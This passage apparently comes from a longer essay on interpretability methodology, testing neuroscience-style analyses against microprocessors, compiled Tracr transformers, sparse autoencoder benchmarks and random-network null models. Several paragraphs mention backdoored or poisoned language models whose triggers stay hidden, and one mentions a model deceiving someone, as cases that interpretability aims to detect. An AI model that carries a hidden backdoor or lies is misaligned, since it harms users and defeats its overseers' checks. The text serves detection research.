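Even if the theory is right, reading the design from the wiring will be difficult. A connectome records connections at one moment, while a learning rule describes how they change. Many rules could lead to the same wiring, just as many sets of parameters produce the same rhythm. Marblestone accepts that a map of connections isn't enough for everything, and favours maps that also record the molecules at each synapse, together with some recordings of activity. The necessary maps of mammalian brains don't exist yet. Marblestone and Payne complain in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that current maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward and social behaviour.

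The argument is therefore a good reason to map those structures, but it doesn't show that neuroscientists will understand brains better than researchers understand language models. A model's design is missing from its weights, but its developers can read it in the code. The code doesn't show what the model learned from its data, which is often what matters for safety. A backdoored network and a clean one can have the same architecture, learning rule and loss function. A description at Marblestone's preferred level would distinguish them only if it included the poisoned training examples.

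The table sets out where each obstacle applies and what researchers can do about it.

| Obstacle | In brains | In artificial networks | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing measurements | Yes: thresholds, neuromodulators, unrecorded cells | No, for anyone with the weights and the code | Recording activity; measuring molecules as well as connections |
| Degeneracy | Yes | Yes: symmetries, and different mechanisms for the same task | Comparing quantities that symmetries don't change; studying several networks |
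| Dependence on inputs | Yes, though sense organs and muscles help to identify signals | Yes | Recording on realistic inputs; keeping the list of what inputs and outputs stand for |
| Several explanations fit | Yes, and experiments to separate them are hard to do | Yes | Removing parts in many combinations; testing on new inputs |
| Hard search for circuits | Yes, in the worst case | Yes, in the worst case | Accepting circuits that may not be the smallest; training models with fewer connections |
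| Design not in the wiring | Partly: reward circuits may be in it, but learning rules may not | Yes, but developers have the code | Mapping deep brain structures; publishing code and training data |

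## Checking an explanation against a known answer

When several explanations fit the same network, researchers need a way to tell whether their methods lead to the right one. They can try the methods on a system that people already understand.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran this kind of check on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped every connection among its 3,510 transistors. A simulation based on this map could run real games. Jonas and Kording treated the transistors as neurons and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as behaviours.

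Engineers can explain this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. The adder consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this explanation they could recover with the methods of neuroscience.

The lesion study disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 1,565 made no difference. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. Transistors perform simple operations such as addition, and none is specialised for a game, so a neuroscientist who concluded that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors", as one might, would be wrong.

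The other methods also found real patterns without explaining the chip.

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | groups that store values, invert signals or control registers (small stores for numbers) | how the groups work together to run a program |
| Tuning curves | a few transistors whose activity closely follows the brightness of the latest pixel | these transistors don't directly control the brightness |
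| Correlations between pairs | most pairs are only weakly correlated | large groups of transistors are still strongly coordinated |
| Average activity in each region | rhythms similar to those in brain recordings | the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality | some true influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator (which holds results) | in Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
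| Reducing all activity to six patterns | patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | how the chip uses these signals to process information |

The simulation depended on the wiring map. But even with a perfect map, complete recordings and any experiment they liked, Jonas and Kording fell well short of what they would call a satisfying understanding.

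Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a processor is unlike a brain, and they advise caution about generalising from the chip. Neurons are slower and noisier than transistors, have far more inputs, and work in parallel on a much larger scale. Brains also evolved, which is a different process from design by a small team of engineers. However, Jonas and Kording point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small and deterministic and has only one type of transistor. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

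The objection is stronger for some methods than for others. Tuning curves may be more informative in a brain, where neighbouring cells often have related functions. The lesion study was crude, because starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Their results show that these methods can mislead, but not how often they do so in brains.

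### Testing the tools on artificial networks

Lindsay proposes testing neuroscience tools on artificial neural networks instead of a microprocessor. The networks learn their tasks, and their units sum weighted inputs roughly as neurons do, so they better fit the assumptions behind many of the tools.

Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, but Lindsay considers this an advantage. Researchers who already know the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing. She suggests that they use the tool to form a hypothesis and then test it with an experiment on the same network. The tool's result then falls into one of four grades:

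1. It shows nothing, or nobody can interpret it.
2. It gives some intuition, but not enough to suggest an experiment.
3. It suggests an experiment.
4. It suggests an experiment, and the experiment confirms it.

For example, suppose a network recognises handwritten digits in noisy images. Demixed principal component analysis might separate its activity into patterns that carry the digit and patterns that carry the noise. If this separation is right, removing the noise patterns should make the network more accurate. If accuracy doesn't improve, the explanation is plausible but wrong. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the analysis tools and networks beforehand and publish every result, including failures.

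Neuroscientists have long assumed that a cell's selectivity (how strongly it prefers one kind of input) is a guide to its importance. In artificial networks, selectivity mattered much less than expected, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. Representational similarity analysis compares networks by which inputs they represent in similar ways. A study of recurrent networks found that the method's results depended partly on features unrelated to what the networks computed, and that analysing how their activity changed over time was more reliable. In Das and Fiete's simulations, another test of this kind, statistical methods inferred connections that didn't exist.

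Some tools are hard to test this way because they analyse rhythms or random variation between trials, which most artificial networks lack. Researchers would have to add these features, and the results would depend on how they did it.

In their later paper, He, Lindsay and colleagues match neuroscience methods to three levels of explanation that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed. For a cash register, the levels are what it does (add numbers), the procedure it follows (add the rightmost digits first and carry), and the gears or circuits that perform those steps. An explanation can be right at one level and leave another unexplained. For example, a list of the components involved when a language model deceives someone doesn't show how the model represents the truth or when it will lie. He, Lindsay and colleagues think most interpretability research has concentrated on components.

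### Networks with known algorithms

Researchers can also build a network around an algorithm they have chosen, so that they already know the right explanation. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in a language called RASP, which has two main kinds of operation. The compiler turns operations that work on each token separately into MLP layers, and operations that gather information from several positions into attention heads.

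One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. On the text "xacx", an MLP layer marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. A researcher can run a circuit-finding method on these weights and check whether it finds the MLP layer, the head and the connection between them.

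*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 such programs with their compiled weights. Thurnherr and Scheurer hoped language models would write the programs, but GPT-4 Turbo got only 57 of 101 test programs right, so people had to write the rest.

Toy models can test a narrower claim. Olah and colleagues, for example, built a network with known connections to compare ways of finding interference weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right features. They generated each 100-dimensional activation vector by adding a few directions from a list of 3,200. They then trained four types of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once.

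When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with mostly the wrong features, and any wiring diagram based on those features would be wrong.

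A method's success on test networks is weaker evidence than its failure. The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions, so the compiled networks lack the superposition that makes language models hard to read. Lindner and colleagues can add superposition by training a projection that compresses the variables into fewer dimensions, but a person still wrote the algorithm. Lindsay warns that researchers who test only on simple, familiar mechanisms may design methods that find nothing else. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a version of parameter decomposition that recovered the right mechanisms in every toy network was unreliable on language models.

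### Running the same analysis on an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain where activity seemed related to the photographs. The researchers had tested so many spots that some passed by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends checking artificial networks in a similar way, by running the same analysis on a network with random weights. That network has learned nothing, so if the method explains it equally well, its explanation of the trained network isn't evidence of anything that training produced. In one example, a simple classifier could partly tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of a randomised language model. A random network still passes on some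 information about which words are in the text, and the classifier can learn to use it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of those models. A separate language model then wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. To score each description, a language model used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature.

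In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions mostly overlapped. They differed more in small models. Scores fell almost to chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared, which removed any consistent information about the text.

A feature in a random network may respond only to the word "dog". The description "the word dog" is accurate and gets a high score, although training had nothing to do with the feature. Heap and colleagues looked for differences that the scores missed by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models most features in every layer still responded to one token or a few. Autoencoders may therefore find more abstract features in trained models, but a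 high average score doesn't show this.

The result of this check can depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of transformers trained on chess games, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that ordinary text already consists of rare, meaningful pieces, such as individual words, which a random network can preserve. Useful chess concepts may not appear in the input this way.

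The conclusion also depends on which parts of the network researchers randomise. If they keep the trained token embeddings, randomise everything else and get the same result, the information was probably in the embeddings. Re-randomising a single layer tests whether the result depends on that layer.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the direction each feature writes at a random value, and in another, the direction it reads. In a third, the write directions could move up to 37 degrees from their random starting points. These partly random autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 compared with 0.90 for how well descriptions fitted the features, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for making targeted changes to what the model recalls. The third version can still learn a good deal, since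 37 degrees is a large change of direction. Even so, the small differences suggest that these measures are poor tests of whether an autoencoder has found the right features.

Researchers can apply the same check to wiring. If units with similar responses are just as strongly connected in a random network of the same design, training didn't produce the pattern.

### Four tests for an explanation

These results suggest four tests for an explanation of a trained network. The compiled network that calculates the fraction of x's shows which errors each test can detect.

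1. **Predict the output on new inputs.** Suppose a researcher has only tried texts of four tokens and believes that the network divides the number of x's by four. This is correct for the last token of every such text. But on "xacxa", the explanation predicts 0.5 and the network gives 0.4. This test catches explanations that fit only the examples the researcher used to find them.
2. **Ablate what the explanation calls irrelevant.** If the researcher's explanation mentions only the attention head, removing the MLP layer should make no difference. In fact, it sets all the marks to zero, and the output with them. This test catches missing parts. It works best with many different combinations of removals, including the adversarial ones that Bushnaq and colleagues used.
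3. **Make an edit with a predicted effect.** If the MLP layer marks each x, changing it to mark each a should change the last output on "xacx" from 0.5 to 0.25. This test catches explanations based on information that is present in the network but that the network doesn't use. The researcher should also predict the side effects, as with the hand edit that changed a model's emoticons.
4. **Compare the result with a null model.** The researcher repeats the analysis on a random network, a random dictionary or, for graph statistics, a randomised graph. This test catches methods that would find a convincing explanation almost anywhere.

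The first test usually takes the least work because it only requires running the model. The last may require repeating the whole analysis, including training a new dictionary.

In Jonas and Kording's study, each game needed about half of the chip's transistors on average. Under a simple null model in which each game needs a random half, about 1,300 transistors would be necessary for exactly one game. The study found 186, so the existence of such transistors, including those needed only for Donkey Kong, is no evidence that the chip has parts specialised for particular games.

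A correct but incomplete explanation can fail a test. Editing or ablating one pathway may have no effect because another takes over, which researchers call the hydra effect. The researcher can check for this by disabling both pathways at once.

An explanation that passes all four tests may not be the only good one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive studies of toy models that found many incompatible explanations for the same network. To choose between two explanations, a researcher needs an input or intervention for which the explanations predict different results.

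### What counts as understanding

These tests help show whether an explanation is accurate, but researchers disagree about what an explanation should provide. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) was an early argument for studying this question in artificial networks.

Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, propose a definition based on function. To understand a brain circuit, in their view, scientists should be able to do three things:

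- simulate its activity
- predict what will happen if they silence cells or cut connections
- generate artificial connectomes that are statistically indistinguishable from real ones

None of these requires a model simple enough for a person to follow. Jain and Lichtman think such models are hard to find in biology because evolution has left brains full of small adjustments and makeshift solutions. They also accept that wiring alone isn't enough for a simulation.

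Meeting this standard for a brain would be a major achievement. For an artificial network, the first two parts are too easy, because an exact copy of the network meets them perfectly. Jonas and Kording's simulation of the microprocessor also met them, yet the methods they tried on it didn't reveal how the chip works. A copy is also of little use for some safety checks. If a model has a backdoor, its copy will behave badly when someone enters the trigger, but having the copy doesn't reveal what the trigger is.

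Lillicrap and Kording (2019) set a harder standard in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, and doubt that anyone can meet it for networks that do complex tasks. They argue that, at least so far, people have felt they understood a system only when they had a compact description of it. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go as well as the best programs do, and any short list would leave out many rules that still matter.

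Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad, human-like abilities to be even harder to compress than Go programs, because much of what these networks must know consists of separate facts. No one could work out from a general rule, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. By contrast, a programmer can write fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. They therefore recommend studying how networks and brains learn, much as Marblestone does, although they accept that someone may eventually find a compact description of a trained network.

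Lindsay is more hopeful. She thinks it is reasonable to expect that a network has some description shorter than a list of all its weights and activity. If extensive testing showed otherwise, she would count that as an important finding for neuroscience too.

Some evidence suggests that training can make a network simpler. In grokking, a network for a long time seems only to memorise its training data, then quite suddenly begins to do well on new data. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall at the same time, as if it had replaced many memorised examples with a more general rule. But the best-known cases are small networks learning tasks with a short rule to find, such as modular arithmetic. They don't show that a language model's factual knowledge can be compressed in the same way.

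Lillicrap and Kording's argument is most convincing for a whole network. No short description could include all the information a language model stores about balloons, let alone everything else. But a single mechanism can be simple. For example, the rule an induction head follows fits in one sentence, even though the head can copy thousands of different words.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler model that answers a chosen set of questions about the network, with a stated measure of how accurate the answers are. By this standard, an exact copy of a network isn't an explanation because it is no simpler, and a one-line summary that gets most of the answers wrong is a poor explanation. The right amount of detail depends on the questions. Someone who wants to predict a model's typical mistakes may need only a rough account of a few mechanisms, but someone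 who wants to rule out a backdoor needs an explanation that also holds for rare inputs.
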